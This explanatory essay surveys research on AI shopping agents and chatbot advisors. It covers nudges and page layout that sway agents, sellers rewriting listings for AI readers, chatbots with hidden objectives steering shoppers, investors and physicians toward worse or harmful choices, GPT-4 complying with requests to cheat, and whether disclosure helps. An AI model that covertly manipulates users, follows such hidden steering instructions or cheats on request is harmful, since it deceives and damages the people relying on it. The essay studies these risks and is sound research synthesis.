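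Clearer instructions help. The newest models in the experiment almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand. Without such instructions, they sometimes missed an option that was plainly better. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 points higher than the rest, the older GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials.

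### Vague instructions and cheating

A vague instruction can also spare people from asking for something they would be ashamed to request. A customer who tells an agent to get the lowest price hasn't asked it to claim a student discount she isn't entitled to, but she would benefit if it claimed one.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how much cheating they ask for. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so claiming a six every time paid best. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

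- When they had to specify what to report for each number on the die, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50% chose the honest examples.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

The pattern was nearly the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. The 15% figure may exaggerate the dishonesty, because anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as asking for some cheating, and a few may not have seen it that way. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent.

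The dial is itself choice architecture. Its designer never suggests lying, but gives people a way to request it without saying so explicitly.

Most people instruct today's assistants in ordinary language, and the results were less dramatic when participants did the same. Participants classified about a quarter of their own written instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents.

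But the human agents were much more likely to refuse. When the instructions called for maximum cheating, 42% of people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a sentence in the user's message explicitly forbidding cheating on the task, but someone who hopes the machine will cheat is unlikely to include it.

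### Nudging the agent instead of the person

When an agent compares phone plans for a customer, it reads the carriers' websites in her place. A preselected box or a "most popular" badge can then influence the agent's choice without her seeing it.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Players saw a table of hidden prizes in which each column was a basket. They could use points to uncover individual prizes before choosing a basket, and their score was the value of the basket minus the points they had used. The researchers then added nudges, such as preselecting a basket, suggesting one at random or requiring fewer points to uncover the prizes in one row.

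| Response to the nudge | People | Models that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the preselected basket | 88% | 94–100% |
| Switched to a random basket suggested after their first choice | 25% | 42–77% |
| Looked first in the cheaper row when another was more useful | 57% | 83–100% |

Without a nudge, 51% of people's choices were the basket that would have been preselected, so the default strongly influenced them too. But four of the models accepted the default every time.

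The scores with the preselected basket would not have revealed this on their own, because an agent that follows every nudge looks competent as long as the nudges are helpful. The preselected basket was usually a good one, and accepting it raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points and brought nearly all the models to between 175 and 179. When the suggestions were random, people still averaged 171 to 174 points, while most models scored between 137 and 166.

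The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of the three nudges in the table. The finding that AI agents are easier to nudge than people therefore applies to most of the models tested, but not to the best ones at their usual settings. With minimal reasoning, however, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. More reasoning reduced this, but even a low level cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum. A company that handles millions of purchases has an obvious reason to use the cheaper setting, and its customers may not know that it has done so.

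A newer experiment used agents that operate a website through the screen, as a person would. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 such agents to a simulated grocery store to choose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some trials the store preselected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product received the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the nudged product half the time.

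Agents with reasoning switched off kept the preselected product 92% of the time and chose the one with the satisfaction label 96% of the time. High reasoning made them slightly more resistant to the default (86%) and slightly more responsive to the label (98%). The paper's statement that a default made a product "roughly ninefold" more likely to be chosen refers to the odds, while the share choosing it increased by a factor of less than two. These are averages, and the models differed widely. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, so the default had essentially no effect.

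Following the label may have been reasonable. The shopper had stated no preferences, and choosing the product with more satisfied customers is sensible if the label is true. An agent that reasons carefully will take such evidence seriously, so a seller can steer it with a claim the agent can't check. A preselected box is usually weaker evidence of quality, so accepting it is harder to justify.

The arrangement of the page can also affect which product an agent picks. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the position, price, ratings and labels of the products in their store. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%. All three models they tested for this preferred the top row but favoured different columns. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference,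 and the bias persisted when they received a ranked list with no page layout or pictures.

The agents were less likely to choose products marked "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those marked "Overall Pick". The shop assigns both labels, so it can still steer an agent that avoids adverts by endorsing a product. The experiment covered only one page of results, without the detailed product pages a real agent could open. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, also found that agents favour early options. It reports that Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found large and predictable shifts in agents' choices when they varied prices, ratings, product order and wording.

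### Writing for machines

Sellers can adapt their wording to agents as well. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

Frey and Ethayarajh coined the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the presentation materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which might sway an agent but would do little to sway a person who is already reading the reviews.

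To look for mecha-nudges on Etsy, researchers had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then measured how much the listing's text helped a second model predict that decision. They measured this in bits, a unit of information. If the second model gives the actual decision a 50% chance without the text and an 80% chance with it, the text has supplied log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68 bits.

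Across more than six million listings, the average amount of this information rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, over 40% of the largest increase possible. It jumped at first, fell back over the following year, then climbed again in late 2024, around the time ChatGPT became able to search live listings. Listings with more of this information also had more reviews, a rough measure of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

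A rise in this measure means that the text makes the agent's decision more predictable, but that decision could be to reject the product. The rise therefore doesn't show that the new listings persuade agents to buy more, or that sellers were trying to influence agents. Sellers may have copied listings that sold well. The timing does suggest that listings have changed in ways that affect agents' decisions.

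Sellers may all end up worse off if each of them tries to manipulate AI assistants. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites an experiment in which sellers wrote page content that made AI assistants promote the seller's products and discredit competitors'. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more of them did, the assistants recommended every product less often.

Filters may not solve the problem. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Cherep, who distinguishes nudges from attacks. A security system can potentially detect and remove an attack, such as a hidden command telling the agent to buy something. But every page has to present its products in some order, so an agent has to be able to choose well despite the order.

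### Delegating through conversation

People can also hand over decisions to an AI that only makes suggestions. A chatbot that drafts a break-up message formally leaves the decision to the user. But if the user sends the message word for word and then asks what to write next, the chatbot is in effect making the decisions in that part of their life.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers, who included staff of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

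They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgments by pressuring them to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could draft a public comment that misrepresents their view, and they submit it because they are short of time. In this last case, the person understands the facts and knows what they value, but the comment doesn't express it.

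A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". For actions, "severe" meant the user was handing over many decisions in different areas of life. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations for each type.

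These rates vary widely by topic. Potential was rated moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean nearly 17,000 cases a day.

Most of these users asked questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer, so they were not being steered covertly. Some later regretted it, and told Claude that a message it had drafted "wasn't me". The study could count this regret only if the person returned to the same conversation to express it, so it probably undercounts the harm. The ratings are also approximate. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

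Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. The method partly explains this drop, because the researchers often identified these cases by signs of regret. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users still held those beliefs.

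A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore encourage this kind of dependence. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training. Anthropic had built this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering ones.

### When delegation is worth it

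Relying on an AI system is not necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment, and point out that someone who uses GPS instead of navigating by the stars has lost a skill but still controls where they go. Similarly, the phone customer may be happy never to learn about phone plans, as long as she gets one that suits her.

An agent can also save her from mistakes. It can compare all forty plans without getting tired, whereas she tends to accept the first reasonable offer. In the basket game without a default, GPT-5 averaged 167 points and people averaged 161. In the grocery store, Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning ignored a kind of nudge that works on most people. A later section discusses "choice engines", AI tools that some researchers hope will use such strengths to correct people's errors.

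Whether she should delegate depends on how the agent's mistakes compare with hers. Suppose again that she would pay $50 to avoid an evening of comparing plans, and that ending up with the $35 plan costs her $408. Since 50 ÷ 408 is about 0.12, delegating is worthwhile if the agent picks the wrong plan no more than about 12 percentage points more often than she would. If she would choose wrongly 20% of the time, the agent can do so up to 32% of the time. If it also reports what it did, and she catches and cancels half of its mistakes at no cost, that limit rises to 64%. A report and a cancellation period can therefore make even a poor agent worth using, but only if the report gives her enough information to recognise a mistake.

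The calculation leaves out what happens when many people use the same agent. When people shop for themselves, a misleading label fools only some of them. If a million customers delegate to the same model, a label that sways it could affect nearly all of their purchases, which gives sellers a much stronger reason to find one. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* proposes diversification as a partial remedy. The phone customer could ask two agents built on different models and check for herself only if they disagreed. That would catch some quirks, such as a preference for a particular column, but it could miss biases the models share, since the satisfaction label in the grocery store swayed all six models.

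## Whether people notice, and whether telling them helps

The phone customer can fail to notice four things about her assistant's advice. She may not realise that it is steering her, or she may sense that it is without knowing which plan it favours. She may know which plan it favours but not who gains, because she can't see the operator's commission. And she may know all of this but not realise that the advice changed her choice, because she believes she would have picked the $35 plan anyway.

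People can know some of these things without the others. A car buyer usually knows that the salesman is pushing, towards which car and for whose benefit, but may underestimate how much the pushing affected their choice. Researchers therefore need a separate test for each.

| What a person may miss | How researchers test for it | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| That there is any influence | Ask whether the advisor seemed biased, or see who mentions it unprompted | A question can create suspicion, and people may not mention what they noticed |
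| Its direction | Ask which option the advisor favoured | With two options, half of all guesses are right |
| Whose interest it serves | See who mentions hidden motives, or tell some people and compare their choices | People may know about a motive without acting on it |
| Its effect on their own choice | Randomly vary what the advisor favours, then compare people's choices with their explanations | It reveals the effect on a group, not on any one person |

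### Noticing the push and its direction

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the first two. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot about two novels by Haruki Murakami and then said which they would buy. The chatbot had instructions to favour one of the books subtly and without lying. Switching the favoured book changed about 36% of choices.

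Participants could earn £2 by correctly saying whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and towards which book. About 61% said it had, and 96% of those named the right book. The chatbot still swayed the people who noticed, though possibly a little less than the others.

Surprisingly, 39% missed the influence even though the instructions had told everyone that the chatbot worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The other 61% may overstate how many people detected the steering, because the chatbot steered every participant, so anyone who would have suspected any seller's chatbot counted as having noticed. In the later and larger experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of the people who faced open, unlabelled persuasion reported any bias. Nobody had told them about a seller, and they had thousands of books to choose from instead of two.

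The 2024 experiment used a hypothetical purchase and a model that is now old. Zac and Gal, whose finding about "top brands" ProMarket described, later had 265 people spend real money. Each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and others used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. This last group spent over a euro more on average than the search group, for products with similar user ratings.

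Participants had lower trust in the AI but still did not detect the steering, so people can evidently be wary of a chatbot in general without noticing what it is doing. A neutral language model that read the conversations did somewhat better, identifying manipulative framing with moderate accuracy.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

People can also be satisfied with an advisor that is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some people made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI advisor.

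One of the three advisors simply tried to help. The second had a hidden objective, which its instructions expressed as a score: 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and 0 for the best. The third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

*PNAS* published the final version in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports its results. The two misaligned advisors multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. A fivefold increase in the odds would turn a 20% chance into about 56%. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

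| Share who called the advisor helpful | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral advisor | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The added tactics did not reliably increase the effect. A company could therefore steer people without knowing any psychology, by giving a capable model the wrong objective and letting it choose the methods. The tactics may have made the steering easier to notice. In the earlier version of the paper, 13% of participants who discussed financial decisions with the misaligned advisor without added tactics mentioned hidden motives without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose advisor also had tactics. With about 40 people in each group, the difference is only about six people.

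A helpfulness rating mostly measures satisfaction, so it only indirectly tests whether people noticed. Someone can suspect an advisor of having a motive and still find it useful. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the advisors had participants' personality profiles and at least ten turns of conversation to work with. But many companies judge their assistants by this kind of rating, and most users of the misaligned advisors would have rated them well.

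### Experts

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians in their own field, neurocritical care. They made decisions about anonymised cases, and each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones.

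When the AI had harmful instructions, 49% of the targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2% when it had correct ones. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. The study compared a good AI with a malicious one, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. They might also have been more careful with a patient in front of them.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the malicious AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 found something odd, but only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering. This matters because a physician who sees bad advice as an ordinary error may correct it and still trust the next answer.

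Another experiment looked at how experts explain their decisions afterwards. For *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to use Anthropic's coding agent to advise a fictional farming co-operative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. The work involved four judgment calls, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to weight all farms equally or give large ones more influence. For each call, a coin toss had decided which answer the agent would argue for.

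The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the coin had landed the other way, they would presumably have chosen that same answer only 14% of the time. If nobody picked an answer because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way however it landed. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other side.

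When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own work than the agent's. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, and none suspected a coin toss.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. Analysts asked to justify a choice will give reasons, and one who found the agent's reasons convincing might repeat them without thinking their origin mattered. It also isn't a mistake for one analyst on one project to accept an agent's preference between two defensible answers. It becomes a problem if thousands of analysts use the same agent and readers mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

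People had trouble recognising influences on their judgment long before they worked with AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed students and estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the estate agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

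People can also overestimate an influence. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the groups. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's reports that advice was convincing, or that it had no effect on them, as proof of whether it worked.

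### A conflict of interest that investors knew about

It is often hard to say whether steering made anyone worse off, because people want different things. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering investors two funds, one of which was always better.

Each investor first decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For a payment of *x* per period, the final value is proportional to

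(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With payments of 100 units, this gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for Fund B. With payments of 40, Fund A is better, at 34.6 compared with 33.0. The index multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the better fund stays better whatever the market does. Economists call the other fund "dominated", so no attitude to risk could justify choosing it.

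Some investors chose alone, while others first consulted either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or another participant acting as a financial advisor. A random draw determined which fund the advisor would promote.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
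| Bank's chatbot, with disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human advisor, with disclosed interest | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points or lowered it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund, with no instruction to promote either, it was right 99% of the time.

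Human advisors had smaller effects in both directions, even though they earned a commission for success. People who said they worked as financial advisors had more effect than lay advisors but less than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments. However, they had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive the conversations were, and a model may rate arguments like its own more highly.

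The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they picked. This made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice. The bonus gave investors grounds for suspicion, but the bank's name may have offset this by making the chatbot seem more competent.

The disclosure was also incomplete, because it told investors whose interest was at stake but not which fund would trigger the bonus or how large the bonus was. If they had known that a random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted, their best response would have been to ignore its recommendation. Averaged over the cases where it promoted the better fund and those where it promoted the worse one, about 63% of those who used the bank's chatbot chose the better fund, almost the same as with no advice.

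Investors also had little reason to be careful. At the experiment's exchange rate, picking the wrong fund when payments were 100 units cost them about 6 pence on average, while the bank's representative could gain £2.50. Someone choosing a real pension fund might check more thoroughly, but the loss from slightly higher fees would be far harder to see and would compound for decades.

### Announced nudges

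Before chatbots, researchers had found that people often follow a nudge even after learning about it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with a default. Some people learned about the default beforehand, and others learned about it afterwards and could then change their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

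In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested whether telling people about a default weakens its effect. They set a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions, then told some participants that the default might influence them, some what its purpose was, and some both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three disclosures significantly weakened that effect.

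These results resemble those for AI, where the labels in the book experiment and the warnings before biased autocomplete made little or no difference to what people chose or believed. But the likely reasons differ. A default saves effort whether or not people know who set it. Many people filling in the advance directive probably had no firm view, so the default gave them a reasonable answer to a hard question. A chatbot that argues for the worse fund changes what people believe about the funds, and they might object strongly if they knew those beliefs were wrong.

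An algorithm can influence people openly, and hiding its influence doesn't always make it more effective. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* compared an algorithm's open recommendations with covert influence. Open recommendations significantly affected political choices, and covert influence significantly affected dating choices. This may be because people think an algorithm could have relevant information about politics, but see attraction as a matter of personal taste.

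### Why disclosure changes so little

The simplest explanation is that most disclosures leave out the information a person would need to correct for the bias. In the earlier example, the sponsored phone plan suits 30 customers in 100. If the assistant recommends it to all of them and to one in seven of the others, a recommendation should raise a customer's belief that the plan suits her to 75%, and she should buy. If it recommends the plan to everyone, her belief should stay at 30%, and she shouldn't buy. The disclosure "This assistant may favour partner carriers" is true in both cases, so she can't use it to decide whether to buy.

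More specific labels help people notice an AI's influence but don't necessarily help them respond to it. The labels in the book experiment didn't show whether an unsponsored book would have suited the reader better. A customer who discounts the assistant's praise for the $35 plan still doesn't know that the $18 plan exists. She could search for other plans herself, but she turned to an assistant so she wouldn't have to.

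Disclosure can also change how the advisor behaves. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisors who had seen it up close. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A chatbot has no conscience that disclosure could ease, but an operator that must add a "Sponsored" label can respond by instructing the chatbot to argue harder.

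People do respond to some disclosures. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* found that, once participants had seen how good ChatGPT's advice on ethical dilemmas was, they preferred it to the alternative in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source and in 47% when they did. The effect is modest and not obviously useful, since the advice was equally good either way. Telling people that advice comes from an AI may lead them to reject some good advice without helping them spot bad advice.

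A disclosure could instead include the comparison that the steering was meant to prevent. The phone assistant could say, "We earn a commission on the $35 plan. A plan from another carrier costs $18 and covers the data you use." The customer would then know which plan she is being steered toward and whose interest that serves, and she would have a way to judge the effect on her choice. The obstacle is commercial, because an operator willing to show her this comparison would have little reason to steer her.

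### When people still follow a nudge they know about

Loewenstein and colleagues took their result as good news for nudges. If a default still works after people learn about it, a government can be open about using it without losing the benefit, and people who object have a chance to choose differently.

The same result can also look worse, because if people follow an influence they know about, knowledge doesn't protect them. A steering method that works only when people don't know about it is dishonest, but a label could fix that. Regulators need another remedy for methods that still work when labelled. Disclosure may even help the operator, which can point out that the customer knew about the commission and bought the plan anyway.

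The right reading depends on why people still follow the nudge. They may understand it and be content with the result, or they may know it exists but be unable to tell what they lose by following it. The investors who picked the dominated fund are almost certainly in the second group, because they were choosing how much money to receive and nobody who understood the fees would have wanted less. So even though the chatbot's interest was disclosed, their following it can't count as consent to the outcome.

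The pension default is a mixed case. Employees who were happy to let the company choose could have learned everything about the 3% rate and still kept it. Those who took the default for advice already knew the company had set it, so telling them that would have added little. Telling them that only about one in ten of the other participants had chosen 3% would have been more useful. If an employee had read that and still kept the default, it would have been much better evidence that they agreed with it.

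## When influence counts as manipulation

The phone assistant undersells the $18 plan by calling it the one that slows down after 10 GB. The description is true, and the operator never told the assistant to deceive anyone, but many people would still call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what would make it manipulation, and their answers imply different remedies and different ways of testing AI systems.

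*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026), lists ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulation. They include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgment. Another is exaggerating the advantages of one option while understating those of the other, which is roughly what the phone assistant does. A good definition of manipulation should cover most of these tactics but not honest persuasion.

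### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. Some of these weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as judging a price against the first one they hear, while others depend on the person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

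In *Invisible Influence*, Susser argues that digital technology makes hidden influence easy, because people stop noticing tools they are used to. Someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail rather than the hammer, and the phone customer similarly thinks about the plans rather than how the assistant presents them.

But some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. That explanation doesn't fit nagging well, since the teenager never tried to hide anything and the parent may still give in. The experiments on disclosure also count against the reply, because many people followed an influence they knew about.

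Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This view fits the phone assistant, since the customer may know that it is recommending a plan but not that it has instructions to favour one carrier. The view doesn't account for the teenager, whose intention is obvious.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink. Taken this literally, the account excludes almost everything on the encyclopedia's list. People who give in to a guilt trip have usually thought about it, and the phone customer compares the plans before she chooses.

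A looser definition of manipulation includes any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. This covers guilt trips, but also a frightening picture on a cigarette packet and a smart suit at a job interview. Few people would call wearing the suit manipulation, even though it is meant to impress and interviewers can learn little from it about what the applicant is usually like.

One reply is that emotions can be part of good reasoning. Fear of a deadly habit is an appropriate response to the facts, so a picture that causes it needn't be manipulative. But as the encyclopedia points out, this doesn't solve the original problem, because we still have to work out which emotional appeals are appropriate.

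The philosopher Massimo Renzo also connects manipulation with reason, but he doesn't require that it bypass reason. On his account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The victims then do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes the phone customer better, because her reasoning works normally but the assistant has given her a biased selection of facts to reason from.

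### Faulty mental states

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. The last ideal explains how someone can manipulate with true statements. The warning "Slows down after 10 GB" is true, but it draws the customer's attention to a limit that will never affect her.

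Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards determine what counts as faulty. Suppose a salesman sincerely believes that everyone needs unlimited data. If the salesman's own standards apply, pushing the $35 plan isn't manipulation, but by an objective standard it might be. The objective standard is easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require knowing whether a language model has sincere beliefs.

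Nagging is a problem for this account too. The parent may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings, and may just want the nagging to stop. In 2025 Noggle responded with the "Mistake Account", on which manipulation works by causing some kind of mistake. Trickery causes a faulty mental state, while pressure makes people act against their own better judgment. The parent knows that an evening of whining is a minor consequence of refusing, but gives in as if it were a serious one.

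The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, is wary of connecting manipulation with mistakes, because manipulators can also prevent them, as when someone manipulates a spouse into giving up smoking. But he allows that the account could work if a mistake can lie in how people decide as well as in what they choose. That seems right, because a smoker who quits because of an invented diagnosis has made a good choice based on a false belief.

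### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation, whether hidden or open, is always careless. Manipulators choose a method without caring whether it shows people good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A teenager who nags, for example, does so because nagging works, and would presumably offer an argument instead if that worked better.

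In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk concedes that describing manipulation as "careless" suggested laziness, and now calls the feature "indifference". "Careless" seems the wrong word for Iago, the schemer in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plans every step. Manipulation depends on why the influencer chose the method, and Iago chooses his methods for their effect on Othello, not because they reveal any reasons.

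The job applicant is a harder case. Applicants wear suits because suits make a good impression, so they too seem indifferent to whether their method gives the interviewer reasons. One possible reply is that this is manipulation, but harmless. In the introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk say that manipulation may sometimes be morally unproblematic or even desirable. This reply keeps the definition, but we can then no longer conclude that something is wrong just because it is manipulation.

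### Trickery and respect

Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover every kind of manipulation and offers eight overlapping ones. The simplest is trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein jokes about being devastated if readers dislike the book, mentions having two children and two dogs to look after, and calls this manipulation. The joke is an open guilt trip with no obvious trick, so it doesn't fit the simplest definition, which requires trickery. Sunstein's broader definitions replace "trickery" with "influence". They cover guilt trips but may also cover condescension, because treating adults like children fails to respect their ability to choose, even though it doesn't necessarily manipulate them. Sunstein accepts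 this imprecision because a definition for law and policy only has to cover many of the cases that matter.

Several of Sunstein's examples involve true but selective statements. In one, a doctor says that a medicine halves the risk of a stroke, knowing that this sounds more impressive than a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Sunstein considers this framing at least mildly manipulative, though it might be justified if it saves lives. In another, a company gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent and overlook high charges for electricity, water and repairs. The phone assistant's description of the $35 plan is similar because it draws attention to a low price per day and away from what the customer would pay elsewhere.

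### Applying the accounts to the phone assistant

| Account | Is the assistant's influence manipulation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if someone intended it | She can't see the instructions, and the framing exploits how she compares prices |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | She thinks about both plans before choosing |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Yes | She pays too much attention to a limit she will never reach |
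| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | The aim of selling the plan explains the descriptions, not the aim of informing her |
| Trickery that disrespects choice (Sunstein) | Probably | The descriptions are true but selected to discourage a fair comparison |

The assistant has to describe the plans somehow, and any description will influence her. The operator might offer this as a defence, but it doesn't justify choosing a description to exploit her. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with an example. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival is late for the interview. The assistant could also have told her how much data she uses.

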